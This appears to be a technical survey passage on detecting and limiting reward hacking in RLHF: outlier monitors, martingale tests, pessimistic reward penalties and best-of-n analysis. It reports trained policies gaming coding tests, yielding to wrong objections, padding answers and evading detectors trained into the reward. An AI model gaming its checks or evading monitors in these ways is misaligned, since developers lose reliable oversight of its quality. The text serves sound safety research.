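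Most developers already have one detector, because RLHF software usually computes the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy during training. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the reward model has become less accurate. If the reference policy uses the British spelling of a word 1% of the time and the new policy always uses it, that one word adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Best-of-270 sampling has a KL bound of about 4.6 nats too, but in the Gaussian example it returns a response that the reward model overrates by about 2 units.

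KL divergence from the reference policy also takes no account of where the reward model's training data lie, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. A policy can move far from the reference policy and still produce responses that the reward model scores accurately, so a KL penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent real improvement.

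### Next-token support

Dai and colleagues instead ask whether the preference data could have contained the response. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Fit a language model to the text of the preference data. In their design, one network has an output layer that predicts the next token and another that returns the score.
2. Go through a new response token by token, and look up the probability this model gives each token after the preceding text.
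3. Call the response unsupported if any token has a probability of zero. Neural networks never return exactly zero, so a working version needs a small cut-off.

To test the idea, Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout an RLHF run and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then checked whether the proxy and gold reward models scored the same response higher. The two models agreed on 75.91% of the supported pairs but only 58.10% of the unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

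Support therefore helps predict error, but it does not show whether a given score is wrong. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the proxy would misrank about 241 supported pairs and 419 unsupported ones, so more than a third of its mistakes would pass the check. Some of the gap may also come from timing, because unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had had longer to find the proxy's errors. A fairer comparison would use supported and unsupported responses from the same step.

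The rule also treats a long response as unsupported if it contains a single rare token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of falling below the cut-off, 18% of 200-token responses will be unsupported, many of them because of an unfamiliar name. The rule could also easily miss the list-writing habit that survived Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, because a reply full of lists uses only common tokens.

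### Outliers in a compressed latent space

Distance in the feature space of an ordinary reward model is a noisy sign that an output has left the reliable region, partly because the features encode a lot of information unrelated to preferences. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model to discard most of this unrelated information. The network maps each response to a short random vector and computes the score from that vector alone. The training loss penalizes the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a standard normal, so encoding a detail that doesn't help predict preferences increases the penalty without improving the predictions.

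After reinforcement learning, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked appeared as outliers in this latent space, far from the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues built an index from this pattern by grouping the policy's responses into clusters, measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference response, and adding up these distances weighted by cluster size. In a PPO run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires running the models on a test set.

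The successor paper replaces the index with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call it the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP:

1. Compute the latent vectors of the reference policy's responses, and find their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. For each response from the new policy, with latent vector $s$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$. A given step counts for more in a direction where the reference responses vary little.
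3. Compare $D^2$ with a chi-squared distribution, which it would follow if the reference vectors were Gaussian. In 128 dimensions the average is 128, and 1% of values exceed about 168.
4. MOP is the share of the new policy's responses beyond that 1% point.

A MOP near 1% means that the new policy looks like the reference policy in this space. The test's false-alarm rate may be higher than 1%, however, because Miao and colleagues remove reference responses far from the centre before fitting the Gaussian, which makes the fitted distribution narrower.

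MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that led to reward hacking. Hacked responses appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. This pattern depended on the compression, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably correspond to hacks. Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop PPO against an ordinary reward model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy did substantially better than one trained to the end, and it also beat one trained with a KL penalty. These early-stopping tests covered one 7-billion-parameter model on two datasets.

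The labels behind this evidence cover only three kinds of failure. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. These failures are visible in the text and may look quite unlike the reference policy's answers. An invented citation is harder to detect. If labellers never checked citations, whether one is real does not help predict their preferences, so the bottleneck is likely to discard that information.

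### A classifier between old and new responses

A developer can also train a classifier to tell the reward model's training data from the policy's outputs. Nobody has to judge quality, because the source of each text is the label. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives a response probability $\rho$ of coming from the policy, then the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{\rho(x,y)}{1-\rho(x,y)} = \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

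A probability of 0.9 means that the response is nine times as likely under the policy as in the training data. Unlike the likelihood ratios used to reweight calibration sets, this method works even when people or unavailable models wrote the training text.

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) developed the method for protein design in *Beyond the training set*. They optimized sequences against a model that predicts a desired property, then made and measured proteins from every stage of the search. The model had low error on held-out data from its training distribution, but as the search progressed, its predictions kept rising and their error grew sharply. Most of the late designs failed basic requirements for a working protein. They found that the classifier's score identified the shift, and suggest setting a cut-off or choosing some designs from each range of scores.

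Damani and colleagues also explain why the ratio is not an ideal measure of error. A model should be less accurate where it had little training data, so $1/p_{\text{train}}$ is a sensible warning sign. But the ratio also depends on how often the policy writes a response, which has no bearing on whether the score is right. They argue that the training density accounts for most of the difference between similar designs, and that the ratio is much easier to estimate.

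That argument may be weaker for language models. A classifier could separate old from new responses perfectly by their spelling and give every new response an extreme score, whether the response is good or bad. The scores become uninformative once the two sets barely overlap, because a classifier trained on a few thousand examples cannot distinguish a ratio of a million from the far larger ones that strong optimization produces. A developer would also have to retrain the classifier as the policy changes.

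### Betting that nothing has changed

Checking any of these measures repeatedly creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied after every batch, will eventually raise a false alarm. Conformal test martingales avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the procedure:

1. Give each new example a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error on it.
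2. Compute a p-value, the share of examples so far that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If the examples are exchangeable, this is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Start with one unit of money and bet on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by $1-(p-0.5)$, which is 1.4 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.6 for $p = 0.9$.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches a chosen amount $c$.

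If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning one unit into $c$ units is then at most $1/c$. With $c = 100$, the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and 14 p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger an alarm.

Ordinary martingales test exchangeability, so harmless changes can also trigger them. In one test by Prinster and colleagues on medical spending data, the shift made the model's prediction intervals cover the truth more often, but the martingale still raised an alarm. Their WATCH method weights the p-values by estimated likelihood ratios, so the martingale grows only if the ratios are wrong or the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In the same test, the weighted martingale correctly stayed below its threshold.

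Weighting is unlikely to help with a strongly optimized policy. If the ratios are exact and a new response carries nearly all the weight, its p-value is little more than the random number used to break ties. The bets then cannot accumulate evidence against the reward model, even if it is badly wrong. The same problem produces infinite intervals in weighted conformal prediction. A correction to the theory also requires that each new example depend on the values of earlier examples but not on their order. Reinforcement learning could violate this requirement if the monitored responses also train the policy.

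### Why a martingale can miss harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested ordinary martingales on simulated data with two classes. Raising the share of one class from 25% to 75% lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. When all the data came from the shifted distribution, the martingales did not grow, because shifted examples are exchangeable with each other. Even when 100 unshifted examples came first, only a small fraction of the martingales detected the shift. When the classes changed gradually, the martingales reached similar values under harmful and harmless drifts. A martingale can even shrink again once its betting strategy has adapted to the new distribution.

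Reinforcement learning resembles the gradual case because it changes the policy in small steps. A monitor that starts after training resembles the case where every example is shifted, and it would not flag a steady stream of hacked responses as unusual. Starting the monitor with many labelled responses from the reference policy reduces this second problem.

Tracking the risk directly avoids comparing distributions at all. The developer chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 when the reward model disagrees with a labeller about two responses and 0 when it agrees. Podkopaev and Ramdas then proceed as follows:

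1. Use held-out labels from the original distribution to compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the old error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the new error rate. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm if $L_t$ exceeds $U$ plus the tolerance.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' miss rates. The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels can arrive late.

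Detecting a rise in the error rate requires labels. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 old labels put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. Suppose the error rate rises from 24% to 42%, the rates for supported and unsupported pairs in Dai and colleagues' test. By this reference's approximate calculation, detecting that rise takes at least 60 new labels, while detecting a rise to 34% takes about 1,000. Bounds that hold at all times require more labels.

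A drifting policy delays detection further, because the guarantee then applies to the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate is 24% for the first 1,000 labels and 42% afterwards, the average passes the threshold only after about 730 more labels. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee. A false-alarm rate of $\delta$ per test then ensures only that false alarms are at least $1/\delta$ steps apart on average, so $\delta$ has to be far smaller than 10%.

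Martingales that use labelled errors can detect harmful shifts faster than risk tracking. On three datasets with such shifts, Prinster and colleagues' weighted martingales raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 examples, compared with 537 to 803 for risk tracking with the same false-alarm rate. The gap was much smaller when both methods only had to limit how often false alarms occurred. A martingale can use any change in the pattern of errors, whereas risk tracking needs evidence that the average loss has risen. Both methods needed labels in these tests. WATCH also runs a martingale on the inputs alone, which can detect only a change in the inputs.

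### Stopping when an outside evaluation declines

Many developers would prefer to measure the policy's quality directly: people or an independent judge grade each checkpoint, and training stops when the grades fall. This is closer to the real goal than any distance measure, but simple stopping rules are very sensitive to noise in the grades.

Suppose a developer stops the run when the grade falls twice in a row. If quality is constant and each evaluation has independent noise, any three consecutive grades have a one in six chance of being in descending order. By this reference's calculation, the rule would then stop the run within ten checkpoints 77% of the time. Requiring a decline larger than the noise reduces false alarms but lets real overoptimization continue for longer.

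If we return to the checkpoint with the highest grade, that grade will tend to overstate the checkpoint's quality (the winner's curse). With 20 equally good checkpoints and evaluation noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the overstatement averages 1.9 points. Regrading the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias. Neither a larger margin nor regrading helps if the judge makes the same errors as the reward model.

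### What the tails of the error predict

For best-of-n, the shape of the error distribution determines whether more sampling eventually stops helping. Let the score again be quality plus an independent error. Among responses with score $s$, the density of quality $q$ is proportional to

$$f_q(q)\,f_e(s-q)$$

where $f_q$ and $f_e$ are the densities of quality and error. Increasing n raises the winning score, so the question is what happens to this distribution as $s$ grows. The following results are this reference's own calculation, with normally distributed quality of variance 1.

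| Tail of the error | True quality of the winner as n grows |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | Keeps rising, and is always half the score on average |
| Exponential (Laplace), variance 1 | Levels off at 1.41 |
| Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of ordinary responses |

In the exponential case, $f_e(s-q)$ is proportional to $e^{\sqrt2 q}$ for large $s$. Multiplying by the normal density $e^{-q^2/2}$ gives a normal distribution for $q$ centred on $\sqrt2$, however large $s$ is. With a power law, $f_e(s-q)$ hardly depends on $q$ when $s$ is large, so a very high score gives almost no information about quality. True quality then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, even though every response comes from the reference policy and the reward model is equally accurate on every kind of text.

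A developer who knew the tails of the quality and error distributions could tell in advance whether a large n is risky in best-of-n sampling, but those tails are hard to measure. Among 500 labelled responses, only about one has an error beyond the 1-in-500 level, and best-of-1,000 depends on errors at least that rare. The scores alone do not help, because they do not separate quality from error. It is more practical to label the winners at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. If their quality levels off while their scores keep rising, a larger n is probably not worthwhile.

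### Training against the detector

A detector that works on a policy's responses may stop working once the policy trains against it. Subtracting the detector's warning score from the reward makes responses with low warning scores more common, including hacks that the detector misses.

Miao and colleagues (2025) subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, and MOP then stays low throughout training. This result is hard to interpret because MOP counts responses for which that distance is large, so we would expect it to be low even if the policy had found other hacks. The win rates are better evidence because GPT-4's verdicts were not part of the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM alone in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts the results were close to even, with 28.2% wins and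 24.2% losses. Miao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength partly by its effect on MOP, although the value they picked also gave the best win rate.

Dai and colleagues build their support check into training by giving every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaving the values of supported tokens alone. They prove that an idealized version converges to the policy that the reward model rates highest among those using only supported tokens. In their experiments, the method avoided overoptimization better than the alternatives. The policy can still exploit any errors the reward model makes on supported responses, and the proof does not limit those errors.

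In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector against evasion before using it. One policy learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without triggering a classifier, while the classifier learns to recognize that policy's responses from the reward model's internal features. They then freeze the classifier and train a new policy on the reward multiplied by a power of the classifier's estimate that the response is genuine. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

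| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | Ensemble | InfoRM | Retrained reward model | Auditing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.7% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 206 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same adversarial responses, so the classifier adds something beyond the extra data. Helpfulness was almost the same as with PPO (78.6 against 79.2), and the policy solved slightly more coding problems. However, it still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that a classifier trained against deliberate evasion can withstand ordinary training. This is plausible, but a policy that is more capable or trained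 for longer might find exploits that the adversary did not.

The effect of the multiplication also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. A multiplier of 0.1 lowers a suspicious response's reward from 10 to 1, as intended, but it raises a reward of −2 to −0.2. Comparison data do not fix the zero point, so a developer would need to set it low enough that suspicious responses rarely have negative scores.

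A detector used only to stop a run is under far less optimization pressure than one in the reward, because it affects only the choice of checkpoint, not every update. A developer with two detectors could therefore train against one and keep the other for monitoring. Developers can test a detector in the reward directly by measuring the share of known hacks it catches before the policy trains against it, then repeating the measurement after training. For the second measurement, people label the policy's new responses.

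## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

The most direct way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the reward model's score before choosing a response or updating a policy. A short argument justifies this pessimism, but only if the reduced score is a lower bound on the true reward for every candidate response at once.

### The argument for a lower estimate

Suppose each candidate response $y$ has a score $r(y)$, a true reward $q(y)$ and a margin $u(y)$, and no score is off by more than its margin. Pessimism picks the candidate $\hat y$ with the highest lower estimate, $r-u$. Compare it with the truly best candidate, $y^*$:

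$$q(\hat y)\;\ge\; r(\hat y)-u(\hat y)\;\ge\; r(y^*)-u(y^*)\;\ge\; q(y^*)-2u(y^*)$$

The first step holds because the lower estimate for $\hat y$ is valid, the second because $\hat y$ has the highest lower estimate, and the third because the score of $y^*$ is at most $u(y^*)$ below its true reward. The true reward of $\hat y$ is therefore at most $u(\hat y)$ below its score and at most $2u(y^*)$ below the best available reward.

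If a developer picks the highest score instead, the same steps show only that the loss is at most $u(y^*)+u(\hat y)$. Strong optimization tends to find responses with large margins, so the second term can be very large. For example, suppose a plain answer scores 6 with a margin of 1, and a padded answer scores 9 with a margin of 6. A developer who goes by the highest score picks the padded answer, whose true reward could be as low as 3. A pessimistic developer compares the lower estimates, 5 and 3, and picks the plain answer.

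The margins have to hold for all candidates at once, because a single candidate whose margin fails can be the one selected. With 1,000 candidates in the Gaussian example, this requires the Bonferroni margin of 3.9 instead of 1.6.

The argument fails when the error is large and the stated margin is small. Suppose the padded answer resembles the reward model's training data, so its margin is 0.5 instead of 6, and its true reward is 2. Its lower estimate is then 8.5, and it easily beats the plain answer. Multiplying all the margins by a larger weight widens its lead, because the padded answer now has the smaller margin. If 1% of candidates are like this, a best-of-100 sample includes at least one of them 63% of the time, and a best-of-1,000 sample almost always does.

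*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes the missing condition, which is that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when every ensemble member overrates the same habit. In small simulated environments, Singha's method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

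### One formula for three ensemble rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like unrelated ways to combine an ensemble's scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score with a distribution $p$ over the rewards a response might deserve, such as an ensemble's scores with equal weights. An imaginary adversary may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

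$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*$ be $p$ multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithms gives, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is

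$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, all the probability moves to the lowest reward, and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands into

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

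where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with a weight of $1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if $p$ is Gaussian.

A two-point distribution shows how much the truncation matters. If a response's true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Variance penalty, $2 - 4/(2\beta)$ |
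| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −18 |

When $\beta < 1$, the variance penalty gives a reward lower than either possible value, which no belief about this response could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because skew is hard to estimate from a few scores and the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low outlier.

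The paper also suggests a default weight. If the adversary's penalty coefficient $\beta$ equals $\tau$, the coefficient on KL divergence in the policy's own objective, the weight on the variance is $1/(2\tau)$ and needs no tuning. The two coefficients serve different purposes, though, and the paper equates them only for simplicity. At the small KL coefficient that Coste and colleagues combined with their ensembles, 0.01, the default weight would be 50, so a disagreement variance of 0.1 would lower the reward by 5 points. The exact formula gives a milder penalty, but at this coefficient it is nearly the same as taking the minimum. With $k$ members, its result is at most $\beta\log k$ above the lowest score, and this bound is 0.016 for five members.

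The derivation does not by itself show that uncertainty should lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian view and derive the same formula with the signs reversed, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At $\beta = 1$ it gives the two-point response 3.33 instead of 0.67. If $p$ were the right distribution given the data, a developer who cared only about the average true reward should use the mean. Lowering the reward for uncertainty helps protect against a wrong $p$, or against bad responses when they do more harm than good ones do good.

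This protection is limited because the adversary can only reweight rewards that $p$ already allows. If all five members score a response at exactly 3, the effective reward is 3 for every $\beta$. Nobody has yet measured how well the default weight works in the paper's own terms. The paper reports no experiments, only an illustration with ten invented scores, eight high and two low.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses in best-of-n

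Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty that needs only one reward model. It reverses an idea from game-playing agents, which can learn to explore by earning a bonus for situations that a small network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error instead of adding it, and call the method caution:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the hidden features from one of its layers as a target.
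2. Sample ordinary responses from the policy. They need no labels.
3. Train a small predictor network to reproduce the features of these responses.
4. For a new response, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Subtract a multiple of this error from the score, and return the response with the highest result.

The policy was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. They used known answers to determine the true reward. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

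| Dataset | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution clearly reduced overoptimization. At n = 512 it raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. (The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and compares caution's best accuracy with the final accuracy of plain best-of-n.)

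On both unfamiliar datasets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response worked best (middle column). The prediction error was therefore a better guide to correctness than the reward model's score, perhaps because a model's typical answer to a reasoning problem is more often right than its strangest one. Format may also play a part. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the final line the prompt asked for, which a simple rule could have checked. For creative writing, the most typical response is unlikely to be the best one.

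Accuracy also depends on which features the predictor learns to reproduce. At n = 512, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features but never exceeded 74.9% when Yu and colleagues used a random network's features instead. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately, but the answers selected with them were slightly worse. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguishes those responses from typical ones.

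The accompanying theorem concerns a much simpler world. Responses to one prompt are vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the true reward is a linear function that depends only on a few familiar directions. The learned reward agrees with it there but also responds to other directions, which have nothing to do with quality. If the true part of the score has standard deviation $t$ and the spurious part $s$, best-of-n obtains a fraction

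$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/t^2}}$$

of the achievable reward. That is 71% when the two are equal, as in the earlier Gaussian example. A penalty that grows with the distance from the familiar directions, and is large enough to exceed the spurious part, keeps the loss below a constant. The achievable reward grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the relative loss shrinks to zero.

The proof repeats the pessimism argument, with the assumptions guaranteeing a valid lower estimate. The assumptions also imply that no response is better for being unfamiliar, so pessimism loses nothing. The theorem's predictor learns only from familiar directions, whereas in the experiments it was trained on samples from the whole policy. Plain best-of-n never gets worse as n grows in the theorem's setting, so the theorem does not model the decline seen on GSM8K.

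### When best-of-n needs pessimism

Caution needs an uncertainty estimate for each response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what is possible without one, when a developer knows only that the reward model is accurate on average. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and $v$ the likelihood ratio of another policy to the reference policy. The average error on the other policy's responses is then

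$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|r-q| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[v\,|r-q|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]\;\varepsilon^2}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The factor $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]$ also determines how many calibration labels survive reweighting, and it is large when overlap is poor. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid this dependence. For any method, there are cases where it falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of the right-hand side, with $v$ taken for that good policy.

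For best-of-n, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v^2]$ is about n/2, so the possible error grows with the square root of n. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The bound is 0.11 for n = 10 and 0.35 for n = 100. By n = 1,000 it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so it is uninformative. Large losses are possible even with this typical error. If one response in 400 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and all other scores are correct and below 1, the typical error is exactly 0.05. Best-of-100 then returns a worthless response 22% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 92% of the time.

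A developer can choose n to balance this risk against the chance of missing good responses. Even with the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the best possible method. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants, the losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

Huang and colleagues reach the better rate by limiting how strongly a high score can raise a response's probability:

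1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight $\max\{0, (r-t)/\eta\}$, where $\eta$ sets the caution and the cut-off $t$ makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through the responses, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and $\eta = 3$, the cut-off is 1, and the weights are 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 3. The top response then has a 60% chance of selection, whereas best-of-5 would always return it. Because weights rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially, no weight can exceed the highest possible score divided by $\eta$. Sampling more responses therefore cannot keep increasing how much the method exploits the reward model's errors. The method counts as pessimistic because it guards against the largest error that the reward model's average accuracy allows, although it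 does not estimate the uncertainty of individual responses.

In practice the benefit depended on the reward model. The table gives the relative change in GSM8K accuracy over a small reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Huang and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
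| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped with the weakest reward model but not with the two strongest. The comparison is also somewhat biased in favor of pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report the best value of $\eta$ but fix $n$ at its maximum.

One of the same researchers later argued that the case against best-of-n depends on how performance is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its response beats a fresh one from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of reference responses that it ranks wrongly. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier worst cases relied on rare responses with very large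 differences in reward, but win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is.

The two results are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the application. A policy that improves 99% of answers by 0.1 points and makes the other 1% worse by 20 points has a win rate of 99%, but it lowers the average reward by about 0.1. The developer of a writing assistant might accept that, but the developer of a system that gives medical advice should not.

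Overoptimization is still possible under the win rate. Sriraman and Block bound the loss from reward errors by roughly n times the share of misordered pairs, so too large an n can do harm. Their remedy, which is simpler than Huang and colleagues', is to sample N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, it picks one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. Raising N further gives a more precise estimate of the top 1% without making the selection more extreme, but the developer still has to choose M.

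### What a penalty costs

Pessimism's guarantee depends on the margin of the best response, so it is weakest when that response is unfamiliar. Suppose a request for a poem yields two responses. One is a brilliant poem in an unusual metre, with a true reward of 9, a score of 8 and a margin of 3. The other is an ordinary poem with a true reward and score of 6 and a margin of 0.5. Subtracting the margins from the scores gives 5 for the brilliant poem and 5.5 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary poem is chosen. Both margins are valid, but the chosen poem's true reward is 3 points lower. This loss can compound during reinforcement learning, because a policy that stops writing unusual poems no longer produces examples that people could label to reduce the uncertainty.

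A penalty can also do harm if it is uninformative. In the Gaussian example, subtracting pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 from the scores lowers the quality of the best-of-1,000 response from 2.29 to 1.87.

Disagreement between reward models may be close to noise on ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model to train two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on responses from the reference policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models. That policy was rewarded partly for lowering the other model's score, which may account for some of the stronger correlation. Still, the difference suggests penalizing disagreement only when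 it exceeds a threshold.

### Choosing the weight without true rewards

The best weight depends on how wrong the reward model is, which the developer does not know. Yu and colleagues mixed the standardized score and penalty in different proportions on GSM8K. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% when the penalty had 40% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. Many settings worked, but identifying them required known answers, and the penalty alone did best on the two other datasets. The ideal $\eta$ in Huang and colleagues' method likewise depends on the reward model's error and on the overlap with a policy that nobody has found yet.

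Quantities that need no labels are poor guides for choosing the penalty weight. The proxy reward is always highest with no penalty, since a penalty can only move best-of-n away from the top-scoring response. Average uncertainty among the chosen responses falls as the weight rises, whether or not quality improves. The default weight of $1/(2\tau)$ needs no tuning, but it assumes that the variance is already scaled correctly.

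A small set of targeted labels is more useful. A developer can run best-of-n with two weights on the same prompts, discard the prompts where both return the same response, and ask people to compare the rest. If the better weight wins 55% of these comparisons, about 800 of them give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it wins 60%, about 200 are enough. The result applies only to that policy, reward model and n, so a policy in training would need new comparisons as it changes.

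### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can also evaluate uncertain responses more carefully instead of lowering their reward. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) that uses a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language model. Suppose a reward model orders 80% of 1,000 pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 85% on the 800 pairs with the lowest uncertainty and 60% on the other 200. The stronger model is right 90% of the time.

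| Pairs sent to the stronger judge | Correct out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 800 |
| 200 at random | 820 |
| The 200 most uncertain | 860 |
| All | 900 |

Referring the uncertain fifth of pairs to the judge achieves 60% of the possible improvement with 20% of the judge calls. The judge would also review the brilliant poem, which a penalty would have rejected. But 120 of the remaining 140 errors are in pairs that the reward model scored with high confidence, so they aren't sent to the judge. Training would reward a policy for finding more errors like these.

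The stronger judge may err on the same responses as the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues showed people and language models pairs made of an ordinary response and one designed to fool a 70-billion-parameter reward model. People preferred the ordinary response in 83% of pairs. Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters preferred it regardless of order in only 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 71%.

### Retraining on disputed responses

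Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement to repair the reward model itself. Their method, Adv-RM, works in rounds:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores above the reference policy's average and a second reward model scores as low as possible.
2. Keep the responses with a high target score and a disagreement well outside the ordinary range, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average.
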